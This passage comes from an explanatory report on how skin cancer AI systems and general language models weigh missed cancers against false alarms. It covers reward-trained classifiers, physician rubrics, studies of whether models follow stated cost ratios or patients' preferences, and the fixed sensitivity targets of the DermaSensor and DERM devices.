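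### Adding local treatment

The second scenario used all seven diagnoses and added local treatment, the best option for precancerous lesions. Here the researchers used the median of the ten experts' numbers for the thresholds and for each cell of the reward table.

Of the 307 malignant and precancerous lesions, the naive rule mismanaged 67 (21.8%) and the reward-trained model mismanaged 41 (13.4%). The threshold rule, though simpler than the reward-trained model, mismanaged only 16 (5.2%).

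One possible reason is that the researchers combined the tables cell by cell, which can distort the experts' trade-offs, while taking the median threshold does not. The result also covers only lesions that needed treatment. A rule that excised every lesion would rarely leave a cancer untreated, so the 5.2% alone doesn't prove that the threshold rule served the experts' values better. Across all lesions, both methods chose the optimal action more often than the naive rule did.

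### Monitoring patients with many moles

The third scenario is the best case for reinforcement learning. It included 7,375 lesions from 524 high-risk patients in Vienna. Of these lesions, 55 were melanomas and almost all the rest were nevi. The melanomas were very early, either confined to the top layer of skin or less than 0.8 mm deep. Such melanomas often grow slowly and look like nevi, so the experts gave only a moderate penalty for monitoring one instead of excising it immediately.

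The researchers trained a separate Q-network to maximise the total reward for each patient, treating all of that patient's lesions as a single episode. They compared it with the naive rule, the experts' median thresholds and a low-threshold rule that used the lowest of the ten experts' values.

| | Melanomas excised, of 55 | Patients with more than three benign lesions excised, of 524 |
|---|---|---|
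| Naive rule | 5 | 2 |
| Median thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Low thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| Reward-trained model | 34 | 23 |

Compared with the low-threshold rule, the reward-trained model selected seven more melanomas for excision, while far fewer patients had more than three benign lesions selected. It must therefore have been better at distinguishing melanomas from nevi, because moving the threshold alone could not have improved both results.

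The rewards may not be the reason, because the reward-trained model learned from this group of patients, while the ordinary model had learned only from HAM10000. The researchers used 20-fold cross-validation, which means they divided the data into 20 parts, trained on 19, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The model was therefore never tested on cases it had trained on, but it had trained on similar early melanomas from patients at the same two clinics. It also had information about how each lesion compared with the patient's others, which the threshold rule lacked.

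The naive rule excised 68% of melanomas in the first scenario but only 9% in this one, which shows how poorly the ordinary model suited these patients. If a classifier gives early melanomas very low probabilities, even a well-chosen threshold will miss them. A fairer comparison would train the classifier on the same patients, give it the same information about their other lesions, and apply the experts' thresholds. The advantage of rewards might then shrink or disappear.

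The reward-trained model also relied heavily on monitoring. Of the remaining melanomas, it recommended monitoring 11 and dismissing 10. It also recommended monitoring 3,045 of the benign lesions (41.6%), or about 277 for each monitored melanoma and nearly six per patient.

Whether that is too many depends on the alternative. The treating dermatologists had already chosen to monitor these benign lesions, so the model might reduce the number of follow-up photographs. Barata and colleagues consider its strategy similar to what experts do with high-risk patients. But the model wasn't very good at choosing which lesions to monitor. About 0.36% of the lesions it monitored were melanomas, compared with at least 0.23% of those it dismissed. With only 21 melanomas across the two groups, this small difference could be due to chance.

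### Does the model follow its table?

If a reward table represents someone's values, changing the table should change the model's decisions. Barata and colleagues report that modifying theirs led to "only minor changes or degradation of results". This could be good news for developers, since small mistakes in the table would do little damage, but it could also mean that the model is not very sensitive to the preferences it is meant to reflect. The size of the modifications matters, because doubling the penalty for a missed melanoma is a much stronger test than raising it by 5%.

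"Degradation" is also hard to interpret. A patient who strongly dislikes surgery should get a model that misses more melanomas and leads to fewer moles being removed. That model may score worse on a fixed measure such as average accuracy even though it suits the patient better, so each version should be scored with the table it was trained to follow.

*CS-AF* (2020), an earlier system that combines several skin lesion classifiers, illustrates a more demanding test. Its developers wrote two penalty tables, one that penalized errors on cancers more heavily and one that penalized errors on benign lesions more heavily. Few patients would want the second, but a system that follows its table should behave very differently under the two. The developers based the penalties on published accounts of how severe each disease is, without asking doctors or patients to weigh the errors.

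Barata and colleagues describe their method, reinforcement learning, as suitable but "not necessarily the best solution". Their data statement lists the dermatologists' answers and the patient images as available for download, but not the ten experts' individual reward tables. Other researchers would need those tables to try a different way of combining them.

### Where patients came in

No patient contributed to the reward tables or thresholds. Barata and colleagues list this as a limitation and envisage doctors and patients writing tables together. The MedUni Vienna press release is less clear, describing reward tables as including consequences from both the physician's and the patient's perspective. Barata and colleagues also write of finding a strategy "while considering clinician and patient preferences".

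The dermatologists may well have thought about their patients when they chose the numbers, but they were still estimating how much a patient minds a scar. The surveys of bowel screening suggest that clinicians and patients can weigh errors quite differently.

Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, propose a model that includes both groups by calculating one score from the community's point of view and another from physicians', then mixing them using a single weight, α, which it learns from feedback. In simulations, α shifted towards physicians when the community's feedback became noisier, and towards the community when physicians' feedback became more biased. This is sensible if both groups are trying to predict the same fact, but if they have different values, inconsistent answers are a weak reason to give patients less say. Because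 the feedback was simulated, the method has not yet been tested on real disagreements between patients and doctors.

### Later reward designs for skin images

Several later systems use reinforcement learning on skin images but reward something other than avoiding harm. *A novel multi-agent spatiotemporal fusion framework for intelligent skin cancer diagnosis*, published in March 2026, also uses HAM10000. Its reward is +1 for a correct diagnosis and −1 for an incorrect one, with a small penalty for each step the system takes to inspect the image. This penalizes calling a melanoma a nevus as much as the reverse error. With two diagnoses, that implies a threshold of 50%, the same default that Barata and colleagues set out to improve on.

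Other developers give partial credit for being close to the right answer. *Skin-R1* (2025), a model that answers questions about skin images, organises diseases in a tree that runs from broad categories to specific diagnoses. An answer on the correct branch earns a reward that depends on how specific it is, and any other answer earns 0. *DermoGPT* (2026) bases its reward on both how close the diagnosis is to the correct one in a similar classification and whether it fits the model's description of the lesion. Both rewards encourage sound dermatological reasoning. But diseases with very different consequences can be close together in a classification, as a nevus and a melanoma are because both arise from pigment cells.

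*TrustMed-RL* (2026), a more general diagnostic system, comes closer to a table of harms. Its score penalises missed conditions (false negatives) more than unsupported ones (false positives). It also gives −0.05 for a wrong diagnosis made without any investigation and 0 for one made after an investigation. These two values encourage the system to gather evidence before answering, but they don't reflect how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than a less dangerous disease.

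These designs, and the one by Barata and colleagues, would not necessarily improve patients' care. Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues (2026), in *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, searched for research published up to October 2025 and found 33 studies that measured anything beyond technical performance. Twenty were done under experimental conditions. Only one study observed a direct effect on how doctors managed patients. In that study, unnecessary excisions fell from 104 to 84 among 190 benign nevi with AI support, and the doctors still detected every melanoma.

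## Whether language models follow stated medical preferences

The skin cancer model needed training on each new reward table. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, take instructions in ordinary words, so a clinic could write a reward table or a patient's own statement of preferences into the prompt. In experiments so far, models have usually changed their recommendations in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount.

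### How physicians' judgements reach a general model

A model's advice contains judgements about harm even when nobody has told the model what the patient wants. Some of these judgements come from its training text. Others come from physicians who compare or rate its answers, since developers can turn those ratings into training rewards. Physicians also write rubrics, which are checklists for individual conversations that award points for good content and deduct them for harmful content. Developers can use rubrics to test a model or to reward it.

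OpenAI published a large set of such rubrics, HealthBench, in 2025. According to TechRound, 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on its 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks each answer against the criteria, and the answer gets a score between 0 and 1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to grade Google's AI summaries of health information. Of the criteria it applied, 28,962 described content to include and 12,218 content to avoid.

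Suppose someone writes that a mole has grown slightly and asks whether to worry. A rubric might give 8 points for recommending an examination within a few weeks and 4 for asking about bleeding. It might subtract 9 for calling the mole harmless and 3 for sending the person to an emergency department. An answer that recommends both the examination and the emergency department, but doesn't ask about bleeding, earns 8 − 3 = 5 of the 12 available points, a score of 0.42.

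These penalties can't be converted into a decision threshold, although they resemble a reward table in which false reassurance is three times as bad as a false alarm. A reward table keeps harm and probability separate, but the physician who chose the penalty of 9 was already allowing for how likely a growing mole is to be melanoma. The rubric also rewards the same answer whether a patient's threshold is 2% or 20%, unless the conversation mentions the preference and a criterion covers it.

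The successor, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026 and tests models on clinicians' conversations with them. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians adjudicated each example. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0, while physicians' written answers scored 43.7. A model can therefore meet physicians' criteria better than physicians do, but that is a different skill from changing its advice for a patient who doesn't share the physicians' values.

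OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) credits physician-led evaluation with helping to shape GPT-5.5 Instant, and lists recognising when urgent care may be needed among the improvements. The company says more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. Deciding when to recommend urgent care involves a threshold, so a few hundred physicians' views on false alarms may affect a very large number of people.

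For *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, a language model drafts each rubric with weights from −20 to 20, and physicians revise it until they have no more changes. People who start from a suggested number often stay close to it, so the final weights may partly reflect the model's draft.

Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite HealthBench's own analysis, which found 55% to 75% agreement both between physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1. In their own count, physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases, so they must have measured agreement differently. HealthBench's developers list risk tolerance and perceived severity among the causes of disagreement, so part of it is probably about values. Physicians disagreed in 25.8% of cases on criteria about emergency referrals, where the choice is often between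 missing an illness and sending a patient on a needless trip.

Graders in other languages have done about as well. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items they both graded. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed on whether an answer was correct for 84.1% of answers. Some agreement happens by chance, especially when most answers are wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.51 in the Japanese study and 0.61 in the German one.

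### Inferring a model's costs from its decisions

A rubric score doesn't reveal how a model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, worked this out from models' behaviour. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four simplified diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The method has six steps:

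1. Describe a patient and ask the model for the probability that they have the condition.
2. Separately, ask the model whether it can decide if the patient is likely to have the condition, and what it would answer if it had to. If it says it can't decide, count that as deferring.
3. Find the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explain the choices, given the probabilities. This uses the same logit model as a choice experiment, and only the ratios between the costs matter.
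4. Work out which action those costs favour for each patient, and count how often the model chose it.
5. Ask the model what the costs should be, and repeat the count with its answer.
6. Write particular costs into the prompt, collect new decisions and infer the costs again.

For example, suppose a false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.5. If a patient has the condition with probability p, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, ruling it out has an expected loss of 4p, and deferring always has a loss of 0.5. Ruling it out is best below 12.5%, diagnosing it is best above 50%, and deferring is best in between. A model that gives a patient a 30% probability of having the condition and rules it out is not acting on these losses. If it often does this, the false-negative loss fitted to its decisions will be lower than 4.

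The table gives the share of each model's decisions that matched the action favoured by the costs. For the last two columns, Yamin and colleagues inferred the costs again from the decisions made with the new prompt.

| Model | Costs it stated in general | Costs it stated for the patient | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred, after a prompt with set costs | Inferred, after a prompt with its own probability |
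|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 77% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 77% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 74% | 95% |

The models' stated costs matched 24% to 60% of their decisions, and the inferred costs matched 61% to 82%. Choosing among the three actions at random would match about 33%. All four models stated a higher cost for a missed case, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied.

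Inferred costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were tested on. They can also easily match the decisions of a model that does the same thing every time. Yamin and colleagues report that models almost always deferred in some tasks, which makes the cost of deferral appear close to zero. For diabetes, the costs inferred for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched 98.6% of its decisions and its stated costs matched none, as one would expect if it nearly always gave the same answer.

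The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the gap. The first question is how the two errors *should* be weighted, which is not quite the same as how the model weights them. The decision question is whether the patient is "likely" to have the condition. A model that took this literally would say yes whenever the probability was above 50%, and so would appear to weight the two errors equally, whatever weights it would recommend. Even so, a clinic can't find out how a model will treat missed disease by asking it.

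### Telling the model which costs to use

When Yamin and colleagues stated in the prompt how much worse one outcome was than another, the ratios inferred from the models' behaviour usually moved towards the stated ones. They measured this movement on a logarithmic scale, so if a model had treated a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm and the stated ratio was 8, reaching 4 would count as halfway. They called anything from 80% to 120% of the way "on target", which in this example means a ratio between about 6.1 and 10.6. Without deferral, those ratios correspond to decision thresholds of 14% and 9%, around a target of 11%.

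GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to reach the target ratio, but its ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, its ratios often moved too little, and they moved in the wrong direction in 25% of settings. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction. Movement in the wrong direction was more common for the penalty for missed cases relative to false alarms than for the penalty for deferring, which is unfortunate because most elicitation methods in medicine are designed to measure the ratio of missed cases to false alarms.

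The prompts still defined "yes" to mean that the patient was likely to have the condition. A model told that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm would have to call a patient with a 20% chance of having the condition "likely" to have it, or defer. Clearer answer options, such as "treat" and "don't treat", might have produced better results.

Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each prompt should reduce the total cost of a model's errors. Predictions that assumed the model had fully adopted the stated costs correlated only moderately with the actual reductions (0.56), while predictions based on the costs it seemed to have adopted correlated much more strongly (0.91). So the models mostly behaved as if they had a trade-off, but it differed somewhat from the one in the prompt.

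In an expected utility calculation, a developer can change the probabilities without changing the utilities. In the models Yamin and colleagues tested, changing one affected the other. When the researchers supplied an accurate probability, the models deferred less, as though they now gave deferring a lower utility. Putting costs in the prompt also shifted the models' probability estimates. Llama's estimates typically moved by 0.22, compared with 0.10 when the researchers only repeated the question. GPT-5 with high reasoning showed little difference, at 0.11 and 0.09.

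GPT-5 with high reasoning made perfectly consistent choices once it was given its own probability, so arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. None of the decision prompts supplied both a probability and a set of costs, although a clinic with a good classifier and a patient's table of costs would want to supply both.

### Statements in the patient's own words

Few patients will express their preferences as a cost ratio. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how models respond to sentences such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". It used two short cases, one about cancer and one about heart disease, based on records of Medicaid patients in the United States. Each case appeared once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 preferences, which came in opposing pairs such as accepting or avoiding risk. Four models answered every version once (2 ×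 13 × 4 = 104 trials) and rated how aggressive their own recommendations were from 1 to 5.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift, as a share of the possible range | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 62.5% |

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but they changed their recommendations by an average of only 0.13 to 0.27 of the possible range (roughly 0.5 to 1.1 points). Statements about risk had the largest effect (0.31) and statements about autonomy the smallest (0.09), though wanting more say in a decision doesn't obviously call for more or less aggressive treatment.

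A small shift isn't always a failure. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so a patient who wanted gentler treatment could shift them by at most 1 point, a quarter of the range. A first recommendation that already suits the patient shouldn't change. Basu has no independent standard for how much each statement should change the advice, and the ratings come from the models themselves. A shift in the wrong direction is harder to justify, but the average shift still counts it as sensitivity.

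This study used two cases and one answer per prompt, so the ranking of the models could easily change in a larger study. DeepSeek-R1 did best here but was the most likely to change its answers in the wrong direction in the study by Yamin and colleagues. It may follow a general statement better than a numerical ratio, or the difference may come from the cases.

Basu also tried six changes to the prompt, using GPT-5.2 and the heart case. Eight preferences had an expected direction of shift. The model shifted in that direction for four of them (50%) with the original prompt, and for five (62.5%) when asked either to score each treatment against the patient's values or to disclose its own default values. It responded slightly less to the patient's values when it had to list them before reasoning. None of the differences was statistically significant.

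### The values a model starts with

If a prompt only partly changes a model's preferences, the model's default preferences still matter. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) compared the default choices of 12 models with the choices of 25 physicians in the United States. They wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that favour different ethical principles: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. One dilemma is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them.

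The physicians often disagreed, with no more than 70% choosing the same option in 24 of the 50 cases. Each model answered every case ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. A patient who asks the same chatbot for a second opinion is therefore likely to get the same answer, although a different model might give a different one.

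Chandak and colleagues estimated priorities by fitting a logistic model to the choices. A decision-maker who repeatedly chooses to protect autonomy at the expense of other principles gets a high weight on autonomy. Eight of the 12 language models fell within the range of variation among the physicians. For the other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, autonomy had 6% to 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

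These weights are less certain than they look, because they depend on how each option was labelled for the principles it promotes or violates. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the ranking of the models by distance from the physicians changed little, but only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top principle. The weights also can't go into a reward table, because a weight on autonomy doesn't specify how many needless excisions a patient would accept.

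A model whose defaults resemble physicians' values may still not follow a patient's stated preferences. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the two models closest to the physicians, but it responded least to patients' statements in Basu's experiment. Chandak and colleagues also found that models' explanations mentioned most of the values on both sides of a dilemma (86% on average) but still favored the models' usual side. When the researchers reversed the value-laden details of the cases, three models changed their recommendation 23% of the time, compared with 3% when they answered the original case again. Not every reversal should change the answer, so this result shows that the models respond to values, but not whether they respond enough.

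### Teaching by example

A clinic might prefer to show a model past decisions rather than describe the preferences behind them. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kohane, a physician, chose which patient a doctor should see first in each of 200 pairs. The models made the same choices before and after seeing 100 of Kohane's decisions on other pairs.

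| Model | Agreement with Kohane before (kappa) | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 |

If the first patient was the right choice half the time, a kappa of 0.17 corresponds to agreement on about 58% of pairs, and 0.05 to about 52%. The examples seem to have helped one model and hurt two, but results varied so much between the three runs of each test that some of these changes may be noise.

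In a smaller test with 20 pairs, Kohane changed the target so that anyone with eye pain came first, and gave the models 81 examples. Claude's agreement stayed at 0.31, GPT-4o's fell from 0.25 to 0.17, and Gemini's rose from 0.01 to 0.08. None appears to have learned the new rule from the examples.

Kohane also told the models to prioritize the patient who stood to gain more years of healthy life, and their agreement with the original choices fell to between 0.01 and 0.09. The original choices didn't follow that rule, so a model that obeyed the instruction perfectly might also have disagreed with them, though Kohane presents the low agreement as poor performance.

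Changing the role a model is asked to take can affect its answers much more than giving it examples. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025) describes a case Kohane presented, similar to the earlier one of the short boy and growth hormone. GPT-4 recommended treatment when prompted to take the view of a pediatric endocrinologist, but gave reasons to refuse it when prompted to take the view of an insurer. The difficulty with this method is that a role brings a whole set of values with it, and the person writing the prompt doesn't choose the numerical weight each value gets.

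### Can a prompt replace the calculation?

On this evidence, a clinic shouldn't rely on a table of preferences in a prompt when it could calculate expected utility. A patient who chose a 5% threshold might in effect get 3% from one model and 15% from another, even if both outputs included convincing explanations of how the patient's wishes were taken into account. A calculation applies the threshold exactly, and a doctor can check each step.

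Newer models may do better. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5, and the studies by Basu and by Chandak and colleagues included GPT-5.2, but OpenAI has since released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 Instant, and other developers have released new models too. A developer can test any of them easily, because the calculation gives the right answer for every combination of table and probabilities. For the earlier lesion with a 12% chance of melanoma, for example, raising the value of monitoring a melanoma from 12.5 to 15 changes the best action from excision to monitoring. A model that follows the table should make the same change, and its answer should stay the same when someone only rewords the prompt.

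A language model avoids the problem if it writes and runs a short program to do the sum, because the recommendation then comes from an explicit calculation. The developer still has to check that the program contains the patient's numbers and a calibrated probability, and that the model reports the result unchanged.

Language models are more useful before the calculation, when patients mention circumstances that the table leaves out. For the earlier lesion with a 4% chance of melanoma, monitoring scored higher in the table, with a gain of 0.52 against 0.20 for excision. Suppose the patient then mentions that they work at sea and have only a one in three chance of returning for the follow-up. If missing the visit is no better than dismissing the lesion, the gain from monitoring falls to a third, about 0.17, and excision becomes the better choice. A model could pick up on that remark and ask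 about it, which a fixed questionnaire probably would not do. The calculation would then show that the patient's answer changes the decision.

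## Who sets the trade-off in skin cancer devices now in use

Two skin cancer devices in use have a built-in trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. DermaSensor, made by a Miami company of the same name, helps American doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a suspicious lesion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in January 2024. DERM, made by Skin Analytics in London, assesses photographs of lesions after a GP has made an urgent referral. In 2025 NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on new treatments and technologies, recommended DERM for three years of use while the company collects more evidence. Both devices have sensitivity targets based on how well doctors perform, and each applies the same cutoffs to every patient.

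### DermaSensor's single cutoff

DermaSensor shines light into a lesion and analyses the light that scatters back. It displays "Monitor" for a negative result and "Investigate Further" for a positive one. Positive results also come with a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the signal resembles cancer. The FDA's decision summary, republished in Innolitics' *DEN230008* (2024), describes the main study, in which 30 primary care physicians scanned and biopsied 1,579 suspicious lesions. Of these, 224 (14.2%) were melanomas, squamous cell carcinomas, basal cell carcinomas or severely atypical moles, which the FDA grouped with melanoma.

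The table gives the results per 1,000 patients with one lesion each, at the same cancer rate. The last row shows what would happen if doctors ignored positive results with a score of 1 or 2.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 83.0% | 54.2% | 118 | 24 | 393 |
| DermaSensor | 95.5% | 20.7% | 136 | 6 | 680 |
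| DermaSensor, scores 3 to 10 only | 86.6% | 49.9% | 123 | 19 | 430 |

Following the device instead of the physicians' judgement finds 18 more cancers and refers 287 more people without cancer, about 16 for each extra cancer. That trade-off suits anyone whose threshold for referral is a probability of cancer below about 6%. If only 6% of the lesions were cancers and the device performed equally well, following it would refer about 42 more people without cancer for each extra cancer found.

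Much of the gain comes from a more cautious operating point. If doctors ignored scores of 1 and 2, the device would find only 5 more cancers per 1,000 than the physicians. Of the 415 lesions with those scores, 20 were cancers (4.8%), so a patient with a 5% threshold would hardly care whether the doctor acted on them. This threshold is for a referral, which does less harm than an excision, so for most people it should be lower than their threshold for surgery. Someone who wanted a referral at a 2% risk of cancer would get little from the device, since 3.4% of the lesions it labelled "Monitor" were cancers.

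The company could have chosen a different threshold. Dermatology Times (2025) reports that other thresholds gave either 100% sensitivity with many false positives or 86.4% sensitivity with 67.2% specificity. A doctor can apply a stricter cutoff by ignoring low scores, but the scores are unreliable. For scores from 1 to 8, a repeat scan gave the same score less than 37.5% of the time.

DermaSensor also has one cutoff for all three cancers. It caught 98% of the squamous and basal cell carcinomas but only 24 of the 29 melanomas (83%), so melanomas made up half of the ten lesions it missed. Dermatologists who write reward tables usually want higher sensitivity for melanoma than for the two carcinomas.

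The FDA summary gives brief reasons for accepting so many false positives. In development, the algorithm had a specificity of 20.6% on lesions that physicians had biopsied. This "was clinically accepted" because finding cancer mattered more than excess referrals, but the summary doesn't specify who accepted it. For the main test, the reason was that a false negative carries a "significantly greater risk" than a false positive. This gives the direction of the trade-off but not its size. It would hold whether a missed cancer were 3 times as bad as a false alarm or 300 times.

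The test's formal goals don't determine the size of the trade-off either. One was for sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 100%, which any test better than chance achieves. Another was a sensitivity above 90%, because published studies put dermatologists at about that level. But that goal leaves out dermatologists' specificity, which is much higher than the device's, at 81.4% in the meta-analysis cited by Deacon and colleagues.

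Doctors don't have to follow the device, and in three studies using images they often didn't. With its help, their sensitivity rose by 6 to 9 percentage points and their specificity fell by 6 to 12. At a cancer rate of 14.2%, that would mean 4 to 11 more unnecessary referrals for each additional cancer found, fewer than with the device alone. The FDA also notes that in one of these studies, doctors corrected 248 missed referrals and introduced 49 new ones. That comparison omits the people without cancer whom doctors decided to refer only after using the device.

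The closing part of the decision summary, which Innolitics also reproduces, has a section on patient perspectives. Its only sentence states that the submission included no specific information on them.

### A minimum for sensitivity but not for specificity

The FDA's conditions for devices like DermaSensor require at least 90% sensitivity for lesions that are likely to spread, or a clinical argument for accepting less. They require only a clinical justification for the device's specificity.

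DermaSensor detected 37 of 41 melanomas and severely atypical moles (90.2%) in people aged 40 and over, the group for whom the FDA authorised it. One more miss would have put it below the 90% minimum, at 87.8%. With younger patients included, the figure was 87.5%. Whether a device meets the minimum can therefore depend on which lesions and patients are counted.

FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) sets the same minimum for similar devices that dermatologists use. The agency's advisers agreed in 2022 that performance thresholds should reflect the harms of false positives, including psychological ones. The FDA replied that it already counts psychological harm among the risks of false results, but it set no minimum specificity.

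This leaves developers a lot of room to choose the trade-off. The order covers two existing devices, both approved by the FDA. FDA (2022) reports a sensitivity of 98.3% and a specificity of 10.6% for MelaFind, compared with 96.6% and 34.4% for Nevisense. The studies tested different lesions, so these figures can't show which device is better.

### DERM's targets for each cancer

DERM sorts lesions into melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, three precancerous or borderline categories, and benign. If it classifies every lesion it assesses as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway. Otherwise an NHS dermatologist reviews the images.

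Unlike DermaSensor, DERM has sensitivity targets that vary by disease. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023), Thomas and colleagues, some of whom worked for Skin Analytics, list targets of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma and two precancerous conditions. In a simple form of cost-sensitive decision-making, DERM reports the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold a lesion crosses, even if a harmless one is more likely.

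Skin Analytics bases DERM's targets on the best clinical performance in published studies, with the agreement of its advisory committee of dermatologists and health economists. The company doesn't mention any patients on the committee. Hospitals can agree locally on what DERM should recommend for each diagnosis, but the sensitivity thresholds are fixed.

A sensitivity target doesn't fix the trade-off, because the number of false positives also depends on how good the model is. When Skin Analytics replaced DERM with a new version in 2022, specificity rose from 41–49% to 70–73% at the two hospitals studied. The company had chosen the new version to clear more benign lesions while keeping sensitivity on target. It could instead have used some of the improvement to try to detect more cancers, which patients who most fear a missed melanoma might have preferred.

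The difference between the targets may also have little effect. The company reports that from December 2023 to November 2025, sensitivity was 97% for melanoma and 98% for basal cell carcinoma, which has a target of only 90%. This may be because many basal cell carcinomas also cross the threshold for a more dangerous cancer.

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) compares DERM with dermatologists in two studies. NICE reports that 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer are cancer, so the table applies that rate to 1,000 patients with one lesion each. A false positive here is a patient without cancer who stays on the urgent pathway.

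| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM, first study | 94.0% | 73.3% | 56 | 4 | 251 |
| Dermatologists using photographs | 97.0% | 71.9% | 58 | 2 | 264 |
| DERM, second study | 96.0% | 45.0% | 58 | 2 | 517 |
| Dermatologists in person | 93.8% | 77.4% | 56 | 4 | 212 |

The differences in cancers found are small enough to be due to chance, but some of the differences in false positives are not small. In the second study, DERM kept about 305 more people without cancer on the urgent pathway than dermatologists seeing patients in person did, and found roughly one more cancer.

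The number of false positives also depends on whether precancerous lesions count as correct referrals. With the newer version in Birmingham, DERM kept 447 of every 1,000 lesions on the urgent pathway. About 70 were cancers, 191 were precancerous or borderline, and 186 were benign. NICE quotes this study's specificity of 70% to 73% as a figure for cancer, but the calculation counts the precancerous and borderline lesions as correct referrals. When Thomas and colleagues counted only cancers as correct referrals, the specificity was 61% to 65%.

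At both hospitals, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics checked every patient DERM would have discharged, although regulations did not require this. With the older version of DERM, the dermatologists overturned 583 of 1,561 discharges. Twelve of those patients had cancer, so there were about 48 patients without cancer for each patient with it. With the newer version, they overturned 734 of 1,783 discharges and found no cancers. Many of these patients may have had something else worth treating, since the hospitals discharged only a minority of them after another review. Still, a second reader can change the operating point considerably without any change to the software.

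### What NICE heard from patients and clinicians

NICE's draft *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (August 2024) called for more research before the NHS used DERM. After objections to the committee's process, a panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for such decisions, and that doing so would have led to a conditional recommendation. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

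In one evaluation available to NICE, 21 people who had been offered DERM were highly satisfied, especially with its speed. Many patients in the wider evidence wanted to see a dermatologist in person. So did the NICE committee's lay members, who worried about missed cancers and doubted that people would trust a discharge from software alone. Most of the 18 clinicians interviewed for the same evaluation broadly accepted DERM, but some others feared that it would label too many low-risk lesions as high risk and lead to more biopsies.

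These views show which errors people worried about, but not how many false alarms they would accept to avoid a missed cancer. The committee came closest to a number when it agreed that detecting cancers was as important as detecting lesions that are not cancer. Taken literally, this gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, as the Youden index does. With a cancer rate of 6%, that would make a missed cancer about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, though the committee probably didn't intend anything so exact.

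False positives in the NHS also harm other patients. NICE heard that urgent referrals delay care for people with painful conditions such as psoriasis, and NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* emphasises DERM's potential to free up dermatologists and shorten waits. Asking patients only about their own scars or worry would miss this harm.

Edge Health's report for NHS England, *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, proposes a different standard, that AI should be right 99% of the time when it rules out melanoma. The report found that dermatologists who ruled out melanoma in person were right 98.9% of the time. This target is hard to interpret without the melanoma rate. In the Birmingham data for DERM's newer version, 2.2% of lesions were melanomas, so discharging everyone would have scored 97.8%. In a clinic where fewer than 1% of lesions were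 melanomas, discharging everyone would meet the target.

### Official routes for patients' preferences

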